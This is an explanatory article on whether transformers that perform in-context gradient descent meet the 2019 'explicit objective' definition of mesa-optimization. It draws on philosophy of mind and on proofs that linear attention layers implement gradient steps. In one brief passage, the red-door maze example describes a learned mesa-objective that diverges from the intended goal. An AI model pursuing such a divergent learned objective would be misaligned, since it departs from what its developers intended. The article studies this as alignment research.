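# Does in-context gradient descent count as mesa-optimization under the explicit-objective definition?

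## The definition and the networks it is applied to

Mesa-optimization, a term from AI safety research, occurs when a training process produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term and defined "optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) applied the term to small neural networks that they had trained on regression problems. The networks' predictions closely match those that gradient descent, a standard optimization method, would give if run on the examples in the network's input. Whether this match makes them mesa-optimizers in the 2019 sense depends on the wording of the definition and on what the networks compute.

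### What counts as an optimizer

In ordinary machine learning, programmers write down an objective function, usually a loss that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. A training algorithm then lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. The base optimizer is usually some form of gradient descent. They call the result of training a learned algorithm, a deliberately neutral name, since most learned algorithms may do nothing that counts as optimization.

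Training might find a network that does optimization of its own when it runs. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among options is its mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer sits one level above the base optimizer and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer sits one level below.

Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent would earn the same reward throughout training whether its mesa-objective was to reach a door or to reach something red, so it could end up with either. Its behavior would reveal the difference only in a maze with blue doors.

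Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The search space can consist of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar.

Other wordings are looser. The same paper's glossary has "internally-represented" where the main text has "explicitly represented". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger described an optimizer as a system doing "some sort of search according to some objective", and did not mention how the system stores the objective. The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that performs an optimization itself, for example by planning, instead of memorizing a good output for each situation. The 2019 paper's main text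 is the strictest of these versions. It requires internal search on an explicitly represented objective, and this requirement is the explicit-objective criterion.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the definition with examples of what is and isn't an optimizer. Learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and improve them with respect to an objective. Planning algorithms are also optimizers because they search through possible plans and pick the ones that do well. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water.

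An image-classifying network is like the bottle cap. Training has optimized it for low error, but it generally performs no optimization of its own when it labels a picture. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as the difference between a system's purpose, which comes from whatever optimized it, and its goal, which it has only if it optimizes for something itself.

The definition does not exclude neural networks. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built a tree search over predicted future states into its computation, and suggest that training could in principle find a similar algorithm on its own. The word "mesa-optimizer" would then refer to the whole network, and they warn against taking it to mean a subagent that has emerged inside.

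### Internal structure and behavior

Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, on "what algorithm it is physically implementing", and not on its input-output behavior. The bottle cap, for example, produces good results without being an optimizer.

On AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition refers to a model's internals rather than its behavior. Two models can behave identically in training, one by searching on an internal objective and the other by using a bundle of heuristics, and then behave differently in situations that training never covered. An engineer cannot tell which of the two she has by observing it in training. Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior and that researchers know little about the internals of networks, so a behavioral definition might be easier to reason with. Hubinger fully accepted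 the first point. But he answered that when the behavior is the same, the training process's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some kinds of solution (simple ones, for instance), determines which model it produces. To say which model that bias favors, he argued, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside.

The argument is that a structural definition is more useful for predicting what training will produce. Hubinger said he did not think the behavioral conception was necessarily wrong.

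The 2019 paper uses a behavioral notion of an objective alongside the structural one. A system's behavioral objective is the objective it appears to pursue. More formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's observed actions. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a brick, because one can always write a function that returns 1 if the system behaves as it actually does and 0 otherwise. By contrast, a system has a mesa-objective only if it uses some criterion in an optimization algorithm of its own.

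Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because there is "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'" and because people understand little of a network's internals. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing it earlier would probably take a purpose-built artificial setup. They considered the closest existing research to be meta-learning, in which a network trains on many different tasks until it seems to carry out a learning procedure of its own. The networks of von Oswald and colleagues come from closely related work and learn from examples in their input.

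### In-context learning

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, passes a sequence of tokens, each a vector of numbers, through a stack of layers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In-context learning occurs when a transformer's predictions improve because of examples in its input, while its trained weights stay unchanged. For example, a language model might see a few English words with their French translations and then translate the next word correctly.

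Translation is a hard case to analyze, so researchers turned to simpler ones. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on linear functions. Each input, or prompt, has the form

$$P = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_N, y_N, x_{\text{query}}),$$

where every $x_i$ is a list of 20 numbers and every label $y_i$ equals $w^\top x_i$, a weighted sum of those numbers. The network has to predict the label of $x_{\text{query}}$. The weights $w$ of the function vary from prompt to prompt, so the network cannot simply memorize one $w$ during training. Whatever it knows about the present function it has to get from the examples.

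Garg and colleagues compared the results with those of known methods. Least squares, the best possible method on this problem, computes the smallest $w$ that fits the examples exactly or as nearly as possible. A cruder method averages the products $y_i x_i$ to estimate $w$ and then applies that estimate to the query.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), observe that an in-context learner superficially behaves like a standard learning algorithm, taking in a training dataset and returning predictions on test examples. By that standard, ordinary least squares is an in-context learner for linear models. They find in-context learning distinctive because nobody has to program the procedure. It can emerge as the solution to another optimization problem, minimizing average prediction error over a distribution of prompts. In Hubinger and colleagues'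 terms, the base optimizer works on this outer problem.

### Gradient descent on squared error

Least squares can compute its answer in one go. Gradient descent gets there by small corrections. It starts from some guess for $w$, often zero, and looks at the residual of each example, which is the gap between the example's label and the current prediction for it. The loss is half the average of the squared residuals. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the method takes a step the opposite way:

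$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w^\top x_i)\, x_i .$$

The term in brackets is the residual, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Each example moves $w$ along its own $x_i$, and moves it farther when the current prediction for that example is worse.

Suppose there are two examples, $x = 1$ with label 2 and $x = 2$ with label 4, so the correct weight is $w = 2$. Gradient descent starts at $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$. The residuals are 2 and 4. Multiplied by their inputs, they give 2 and 8, which average 5, so the first step moves $w$ to 0.5 and reduces the loss from 5 to about 2.8. For a query of $x = 3$, the prediction rises from 0 to 1.5. A second step moves $w$ to 0.875 and the prediction to about 2.6, and further steps bring the prediction closer to the correct value of 6.

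When the guess starts at zero, the residuals equal the labels, and the first step sets $w$ to $\eta$ times the average of $y_i x_i$. Apart from the factor $\eta$, this is the crude averaging method that Garg and colleagues compared their transformers with.

Gradient descent is relevant here in two ways. In training, it is the base optimizer, which adjusts the transformer's weights over a great many prompts, and nobody disputes that it is an optimizer. The dispute is about in-context gradient descent, which, if a network does it, adjusts the $w$ of one small regression problem within a single forward pass. It uses a loss computed from the examples in the prompt, and the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

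### Linear self-attention

Self-attention is the part of a transformer that lets one token draw on others. The layer multiplies each token $e_i$ by three matrices of trained weights to get a key $k_i$, a query $q_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update token $j$, it takes the dot product of $q_j$ with every token's key to score how well they match. In standard attention, the softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the values.

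Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out and uses the scores as they are:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i} v_i \,(k_i^\top q_j),$$

with $P$ one more matrix of trained weights. A full layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, side by side and adds the results.

According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a comparison of designs of this kind, removing the softmax also removes the normalization that reweights earlier tokens for each new query and the sharpness that lets a layer concentrate on a few of them. In the plain additive form, stored items then interfere with one another. However, the model can keep one running sum of values multiplied by keys, a sort of memory matrix, instead of comparing each query with every earlier key.

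Theorists like linear self-attention for a different reason. It contains only multiplications and additions, so they can work out on paper what a layer does to a prompt and compare the result, term by term, with a known algorithm. Such results may not fully carry over to language models. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same simplified layer to study models that look up documents. It presents the exact correspondence with gradient descent as a feature of a controlled setting and notes that modern language models are deep and nonlinear.

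### The claim at issue

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that, with suitable weights, one linear self-attention layer changes its tokens exactly as one gradient step on a regression loss would. They then trained transformers on regression tasks and compared them with gradient descent. Their abstract states that "trained Transformers become mesa-optimizers", and their introduction cites the 2019 paper, so they knew of the term's earlier use.

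In the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post summarizing the work, one reader took the work as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice, and another objected that the networks contain no explicitly represented objective.

The 2019 examples could support either side. Learning algorithms are among the optimizers, and a network that takes in a dataset and returns predictions looks like a learning algorithm from the outside. Image classifiers are among the non-optimizers, and they too are trained networks that pass an input through layers of fixed weights. Outward behavior cannot settle the question under the definition. The answer depends on whether a transformer whose forward pass reproduces steps of gradient descent is internally searching among options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it.

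## Turning the definition into tests

The 2019 definition sets four conditions for a system to be an optimizer. A process must run inside the system, there must be a space of options, the process must search that space for options that score high, and the objective used to score them must be explicitly represented. A system that fails any of these conditions is not an optimizer in this sense, however good its outputs are.

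The process must be internal, which excludes systems whose good results come from selection that happened elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of plants, which only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. They also exclude tabular models, which learn a separate output for every input during training and then only look it up.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests measuring optimization in bits, by counting how many times an optimizer halves the space of options. Picking one option out of eight takes three bits. Training can do this work in advance, or the trained system can do it when it runs. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so training can do all of the work. The best chess and Go programs of 2019 had tree search built in and did much of the work during the game. A test of whether a process is internal therefore has to check when the options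 are narrowed down.

The space of options is the easiest condition to meet, since nearly every system has more than one possible output. Whether a system counts as an optimizer therefore depends mostly on "searching" and "explicitly represented", both of which can be read in several ways. Hubinger and colleagues admit that no precise general definition of an optimizer exists, so their examples have to serve as the guide. A usable reading has to include the systems they call optimizers and exclude the ones they don't.

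### What "explicitly represented" could mean

Take again the regression problem with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4. Its squared-error loss for a weight $w$ is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(2 - w)^2 + (4 - 2w)^2\right].$$

On a strong reading, a system represents this objective explicitly only if it contains a component that takes an option and returns its score. For example, the component returns 1.25 for $w = 1$ and 0 for $w = 2$. An engineer could extract this component and use it to score weights that the system would never have evaluated.

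Under a less strict, middle reading, the system must store and use quantities derived from the objective, such as errors, but need not compute the loss. Gradient descent uses the residuals in this way. Stored residuals would not count if someone could change them without changing what the system does next.

A weak reading of the definition requires only that the form of the computation determine the objective. Suppose a system receives inputs 1 and 2 with labels 2 and 4. It multiplies each input by its label, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs. The result is $(2 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 2$, the weight with the lowest squared error. The system never computes a loss or a residual, but its formula is correct for squared error and would be wrong for most other objectives.

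The weak reading is too broad, because without some further restriction it gives every computation an explicit objective. Suppose the second label is 5 instead of 4. The formula above then gives 2.4, while a cruder formula that averages the ratios of label to input gives 2.25. The cruder formula doesn't give the least-squares answer, but its output minimizes the total squared distance from the two ratios, so it has an objective too. In general, if a computation returns $f(x)$, its output is the value of $y$ that minimizes $(y - f(x))^2$.

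### Dennett's chess program

Philosophers of mind have argued over a very similar question about beliefs and goals instead of loss functions. Much of the argument goes back to an anecdote of Daniel Dennett's, which Cummins (1986) quotes in *Inexplicit Information*. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

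Cummins describes several ways this could happen. The program might consider its pieces from lowest rated to highest, going to the next piece whenever it finds no acceptable move. If its scoring favors aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. Or the program might use poor tactics for controlling the center, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins remarks that in this case getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

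The program might also contain the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Cummins argues that the program would still only execute this rule, not represent it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the position of the pieces, because it builds a record of the position as it runs and consults that record later. If the program is stored in a file, the file is a representation for the interpreter that runs the program, not for the chess player. By the same reasoning, a loss function written in a training script is not part of the network that the script produces.

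Cummins thinks this kind of unrepresented information is real and that psychology can't do without it, but he calls it inexplicit. This is awkward for the weak reading, because an objective that exists only in the form of a computation is not explicit in his sense, even though it may well explain what the system does.

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher best known for the idea that thought has a language-like code, held a stricter view, with the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) presents him as replying that examples like Dennett's are derivative. People once called all sorts of liquids water, but H₂O was what quenched their thirst. Likewise, people ascribe beliefs and desires freely, but the ascriptions explain behavior only in the core cases, where an inner state with the right content causes it.

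Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness* that the slogan has a limit. Fodor did not require a system to represent every rule it follows. If it had to read each rule before following it, it would need another rule for the reading, and so on without end. Some processes therefore have to be hardwired, and only the things they work on must be explicit.

For gradient descent, this reading would make a residual explicit if a distinct structure in the system carries its value and drives the update by doing so. The rule that turns residuals into a step can be hardwired. It is less clear whether an explicit residual amounts to an explicit objective, because the residuals contain everything needed to compute the loss but also everything needed to compute other losses. For example, squared error and absolute error use the same residuals, but a gradient step on squared error weights each example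 by the size of its residual, while a step on absolute error uses only the sign. Identifying the objective therefore also requires looking at how the system uses the residuals, so the middle reading partly relies on the weak one.

Dennett's account of explicitness was nearly as strict as Fodor's. In the definition that Chandler quotes, information is explicit if the system contains a physically structured object, such as a formula, in the functionally relevant place, along with an interpretation for it and some mechanism for reading it. The definition is close to the strong reading, since it excludes the goal of getting the queen out but would include a stored loss function that another part of the system reads. Dennett and Fodor disagreed about whether anything inexplicit can explain behavior. In his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett granted that the view that beliefs are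 real inner states was worth trying as a bold simplification, but he saw no argument from the usefulness of talking about beliefs to the existence of such states.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh held in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that explicitness is mainly a matter of how quickly a system can access and use information. According to Chandler, he set the limit at constant time, meaning a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem. By that standard, a stored residual is explicit because the system can use it at once. The loss is less clearly explicit because the system has to square all the residuals and add them up, which takes longer with more examples unless it can do the additions in parallel. According to Steiner, Kirsh also kept a structural requirement that representations be physically distinct.

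Steiner objects that ease of access describes what a system can do, not what is present in it, since a system may not be using information that it could easily retrieve. He proposes that a content is explicit at a given moment if a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content is then active. The structure may be spread over many units and may share some of them with other structures. But if two contents occupy exactly the same units, neither is explicit. This is often the case with a neural network's connection weights, each of which helps to store many things. An objective that existed only in trained weights would usually fail Steiner's test, but an error carried by a pattern of activity during a forward pass could meet it.

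*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) looks for a position between the structural view and the process view, and treats explicitness as a continuous dimension. That may be right about minds, but a yes-or-no definition then needs a cut-off, and Hubinger and colleagues don't give one.

An observer can misread even a component that plainly returns scores. On AXRP, Filan described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which holds the length of a path, and another called "my_maximizer", which holds a function that minimizes. Someone who reads only the names will conclude that the program looks for long paths, when it finds the shortest one. Hubinger answered that the program's mesa-objective is the negative of the function it stores. So the strong reading also requires checking how the rest of the system uses the score.

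### What "search" could mean

The same regression problem illustrates the readings of "search". A system searches by comparison if it tries the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, finds that their losses are 5, 1.25, 0 and 1.25, and keeps 2 because it has the lowest loss. Gradient descent works by improvement, adjusting its current weight without having to compare two candidates. The formula that divides one sum by another computes the best weight directly, without producing any other candidate.

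Search can't mean only comparing candidates. That description fits planning algorithms, but Hubinger and colleagues also count learning algorithms as optimizers, and most of those improve a single set of parameters. They describe gradient descent as a form of local search and refer to a class of optimizers based on "local hill-climbing". They also say that Universal Planning Networks, a learned system with gradient descent built into its planning, performs optimization. The definition doesn't specify how many steps of improvement are needed to count as a search.

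Direct computation is a more doubtful case. One can argue for including it, because an exact formula returns what a perfect search would, and mathematicians ordinarily call finding a minimum optimization whatever the method. But none of the 2019 paper's examples is clearly direct computation, and one passage gives a reason to exclude it. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a training process that penalizes running time will work out useful heuristics in advance instead of leaving the optimizing to the trained system. This leads them to conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative.

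Some circuit finds the best $w$ for two examples, with numbers of a fixed length, using the fewest possible gates. If arriving at the best option counted as searching, and the form of the computation were enough to make the objective explicit, that circuit would be an optimizer and the conjecture would be false from the start. Presumably they would not have proposed it if they had read their definition that way. This inference rests on one speculative remark, so it is weak evidence, but it agrees with the examples.

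### Checking the readings against the examples

For the requirement of an explicit objective alone, the readings sort the cases as follows.

| System | Optimizer in the 2019 paper? | Strong | Middle | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that scores possible plans | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gradient descent that evaluates its loss | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gradient descent that computes only the gradient | Yes, as a learning algorithm | Fail | Pass | Pass |
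| Image classifier | Not in general | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Bottle cap | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The main difficulty for the strong reading is that gradient descent can run without computing a loss value. A programmer can derive the gradient on paper and write code for the update alone. Many programs also compute the loss so that somebody can watch it fall, but the update doesn't need it. It would be odd if deleting the line that computes the loss turned an optimizer into something else, and Hubinger and colleagues list learning algorithms as optimizers without making an exception for this case. A defender of the strong reading could reply that Hubinger and colleagues had ordinary training software in mind, in which the programmer writes down a loss function and the software derives the gradient from it. That is probably true, but then whether a program counts as an optimizer depends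 on a programming convenience.

The image classifier fails the strong reading because no component takes a label as input and scores it. Outputting the label with the highest score resembles comparing options, but the network computes the scores for all the labels together from the image, each with weights that training has tuned for that label. Deep Q-networks, or DQN agents, choose their actions in much the same way, by computing a value for every available action and taking the highest. Hubinger and colleagues write that a DQN agent would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, and that this would make it a mesa-optimizer. Evidently, they did not consider picking the top entry from a list of outputs enough. The distinction is fine, though, since an engineer could rebuild such a network to take one action at a time as an input.

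The middle reading also has a problem, because it gives a digital thermostat an explicit objective. The thermostat computes the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature and uses this stored error to switch the heating on or off. When Filan raised the case on AXRP, Hubinger called it a bit of an edge case but agreed that it was probably a good example of a system with a behavioral objective and no mesa-objective. The other conditions can exclude the thermostat, because the step-by-step improvement happens in the room and the device holds no candidate that it revises internally. The middle reading therefore works only together with a test for internal search.

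Chandler, writing about desires rather than optimizers, suggests a restriction that might rescue the weak reading. He ascribes a tacit desire to an organism if its behavior has the biological function of bringing something about. This rules out planets, which follow Kepler's laws but have no function. It includes a fungus that strangles roundworms, and Chandler accepts that the fungus wants to kill them. The restriction is still too loose for the 2019 definition. Classifiers also have a function, since training selected them for low error, but in Hubinger and colleagues' terms that is a purpose, not a goal.

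So the middle reading, combined with search by comparison or by improvement, fits the examples best. The strong reading is arguably closer to the words "explicitly represented", but it excludes some ordinary learning algorithms.

Humans are the remaining case, and the hardest to check. The 2019 paper treats them as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution and mentions an objective function "stored in the human brain". An early commenter on the paper asked whether humans were a central example of the definition, and whether most mesa-optimizers would represent their objectives about as explicitly as humans do. The commenter guessed that they would if progress came mainly from larger models, but that carefully designed architectures would lead to more explicit objectives. On AXRP, Hubinger called humans mesa-optimizers of a "relatively non-central" kind. He thought people clearly search and plan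 at least some of the time, but he could not say what their mesa-objective is. Nobody has isolated a part of the brain that takes a plan and returns its score, so it is an open question whether humans meet the definition under the strong reading.

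## One attention layer as one gradient step

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* gives a short proof that one linear self-attention layer can reproduce a gradient step. Changing the labels can have the same effect on the loss as changing the regression weight, so the layer can take the step by editing the labels in its tokens.

### Changing the labels instead of the weight

Suppose a gradient step changes the regression weight from $w$ to $w + \Delta w$. The new residual of example $i$ is

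$$y_i - (w + \Delta w)^\top x_i = (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i) - w^\top x_i .$$

The right-hand side is the residual the old weight would have if the label were $y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i$. Updating the weight and keeping the labels therefore gives the same loss as keeping the weight and subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each label. If the weight starts at zero and stays there, the edited labels are the residuals.

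The query has no known label, so its token initially has a zero in the label slot. The layer subtracts $\Delta w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ from this slot too. The slot then contains the negative of the new prediction, and a final multiplication by $-1$ gives the prediction.

To take the step, then, each token $j$ needs only the number $\Delta w^\top x_j$. By the gradient formula for the averaged loss, this is

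$$\Delta w^\top x_j = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w^\top x_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j) .$$

Each term is a residual multiplied by the dot product of two inputs. Linear self-attention computes sums of this form, since it adds up values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query.

### The weight matrices

Each example becomes one token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, with the input on top and the label underneath. The query token is $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. For a regression weight that starts at zero, the matrices are

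$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I ,$$

where $I$ is an identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix erases the input and flips the sign of the label. The projection $P$ multiplies the result by the step size. The layer adds all this to token $j$, which becomes

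$$\begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_j \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j \end{pmatrix} .$$

If the regression weight starts at a nonzero $w_0$, the zero in the bottom left of $W_V$ becomes $w_0^\top$. The value is then $w_0^\top x_i - y_i$, which is minus the residual, and the query's label slot has to start at $-w_0^\top x_{\text{query}}$.

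The query must not count as an example. In the first layer, the query adds nothing to the sum when $w_0 = 0$, because its label slot holds a zero. In later layers the slot is no longer zero, so the exact construction uses only the example tokens for keys and values.

Other weights work equally well. The weights affect the output only through the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and multiplying the first product by any nonzero number while dividing the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

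The construction requires each label to be in the same token as its input. Hagiwara (2025) points out in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* that a linear attention layer always multiplies three matrices derived from its input, so the input has to be arranged carefully to get a simpler product. Adding bias matrices to the layer removes much of this restriction. Von Oswald and colleagues instead prove that an extra attention layer in front can copy each label into the token of its input. When they trained a two-layer network on alternating input and label tokens, its loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two. Just before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token, as expected if the layer was copying. But training took about ten times as long and succeeded only with softmax in the first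 layer.

### A worked example

A small case has two examples, $x = 1$ with label 2 and $x = 2$ with label 3, and a query of $x = 3$. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. Because the loss sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, $P$ is 0.1 times the identity matrix.

Ordinary gradient descent multiplies each residual by its input and adds the results, which gives $2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 2 = 8$. The new weight is 0.8, and the prediction for the query is $0.8 \cdot 3 = 2.4$.

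The attention layer starts with the example tokens $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ and the query token $(3, 0)$. The query's scores with the two examples are $1 \cdot 3 = 3$ and $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, and the examples' values are $-2$ and $-3$. The layer adds $0.1 \cdot (-2 \cdot 3 - 3 \cdot 6) = -2.4$ to the query's label slot. After the sign is flipped, the prediction is again 2.4.

The same layer also updates the other two tokens. The first label falls from 2 to 1.2, and the second from 3 to 1.4. The new labels are the residuals for a weight of 0.8, although no token contains the number 0.8.

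A second layer with the same matrices treats 1.2 and 1.4 as its labels and so takes the next gradient step. In terms of the implied weight, every layer applies the rule

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(8 - 5w) = 0.5\,w + 0.8 .$$

| Layers applied | Implied weight | Labels stored in the tokens | Loss | Prediction for $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 3 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2, 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
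| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Limit | 1.6 | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The loss approaches 0.1 rather than zero because no single weight fits both examples. An observer calculates the implied weight and the loss; the tokens contain only the inputs, the stored labels and the query's slot.

Whether the weight change appears as an intermediate result depends on the order in which a program evaluates linear attention. The program can first add up the products of values and keys, then multiply by the query. In this example the sum is $-8$, which is the first weight change apart from the sign and the step size. The layer's output is the same in either order.

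### What training produces

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Training might find quite different ones, so von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear layers and compared them with the construction.

In most of their experiments, each task had 10 examples, and each input had 10 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For each task, they drew new regression weights from a normal distribution and used them to compute the labels without noise. The layer started from small random weights and trained on batches of 2,048 new tasks to minimize the squared error on the query. For comparison, they built a second layer from the construction and tuned its only free parameter, the step size, on 10,000 tasks.

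They then gave both layers 10,000 new tasks and measured how far apart the predictions were. They also compared the layers' sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes with each number in the query's input. Each layer's prediction is linear in the query, so its sensitivities are the regression weights it implicitly uses. These weights can therefore be recovered from the layer's inputs and outputs, even though the tokens don't store them. Across five training runs, the two layers' predictions, implied weights and losses agreed almost perfectly.

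Two different algorithms could still agree this closely, so the paper also compares the weights. It first corrects for the arbitrary scaling between the two combined matrices, then averages the trained matrices with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers. If the trained layer had computed its predictions differently, averaging would probably have raised the loss. Plots of the rescaled matrices also show the match.

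When the inputs or the true regression weights were larger than in training, the trained layer's loss rose just as gradient descent's did. Both methods diverged when applied repeatedly, but with each update scaled to 0.75 of its size, both steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions.

In some runs, the loss barely fell for a long time and then dropped suddenly, though adding a second attention head largely fixed this. The result also depends on training with enough different tasks. Layers trained on a very small fixed set of tasks did not match gradient descent, while layers trained on a fixed set of more than 2,048 matched it almost perfectly.

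For this one-layer network, the evidence covers the internal computation as well as the behavior, as a structural definition requires. In a comment on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the forum post about the work, Von Oswald agreed that the claim of a mechanistic understanding holds only for transformers made of self-attention alone, and said he had tried to limit the claim to the simple problems studied. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks, which read the examples one at a time and have no attention layers, also learn the algorithm when trained on in-context regression.

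### Why one step is the best a single layer can do

Three groups proved in 2023 that the match between an attention layer and one gradient step results from minimizing the training loss. All three studied a single linear attention layer with one head, trained on regression tasks with normally distributed inputs.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, looked at noisy labels and at inputs whose components are independent with equal variance. They showed that every layer with the lowest possible training loss gives the prediction

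$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x_{\text{query}} ,$$

which is one gradient step from zero on the summed loss, with a definite best value for $\eta$.

On this problem the ideal predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large weights. The layer's training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight and the ridge solution. The layer cannot reach that solution, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix and a single linear layer can only multiply and add. Mahankali and colleagues use the fact that the distribution of tasks stays the same when all the inputs are rotated or all the labels change sign. These symmetries imply that replacing the ridge solution in this distance with $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$ changes the loss only by another constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the layer's implied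 weight equals this sum.

"Best" here means best for a very limited device. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, give the optimal step size on the averaged loss for noiseless labels and $d$ numbers per input. It is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + (d+1)/n} .$$

With 10 examples and 10 numbers per input, this comes to about 0.48, so the squared error is still about 52 percent of what it would be if the layer always predicted zero. Least squares would recover the true weights exactly from the same examples. With 100 examples, the layer's error falls to about 10 percent.

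The limits of the layer also explain a surprising result about nonlinear tasks. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear functions with others, including random neural networks of any depth, but kept the same two symmetries in the distribution of functions. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, possibly with a different step size. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using the labels in a more complicated way. A squared-error regression loss can therefore fit the layer's computation because of what the layer is able to compute, even when nonlinear functions generated the data.

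#### Inputs with unequal variances

A plain gradient step works badly when some components of the input vary more than others. If one component has variance 4 and another has variance 1, the average of $y_i x_i$ over many examples is close to $(4w_1, w_2)$, so a step from zero makes the first weight four times too large relative to the second. Preconditioned gradient descent corrects this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix before the step. Here the matrix would divide the first component by 4.

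Ahn and colleagues proved that the best single layer does something very similar. If the inputs have covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which records the variances and correlations of the components, and the true weights have equal variance, then the layer multiplies the gradient by the inverse of

$$\Gamma = \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{n}\, I ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances. For long prompts $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$. For short ones the last term makes the layer more cautious, since a few examples say little about the weight. Mahankali and colleagues made a different assumption about how the true weights vary and got exactly $\Lambda^{-1}$, apart from the step size.

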